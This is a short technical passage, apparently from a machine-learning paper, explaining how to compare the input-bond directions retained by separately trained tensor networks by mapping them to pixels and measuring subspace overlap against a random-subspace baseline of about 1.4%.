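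Separately trained networks use different coordinates on their bonds, so comparing their retained directions coordinate by coordinate would be misleading. At the input bond, one can map the directions back to pixels and measure how much the spaces they span overlap. For two random 14-dimensional subspaces of a 1,024-pixel space, a vector in one has on average only about 1.4% of its squared length in the other. If networks trained from different seeds overlap no more than this, the retained patterns are specific to individual training runs and provide little information about the task.
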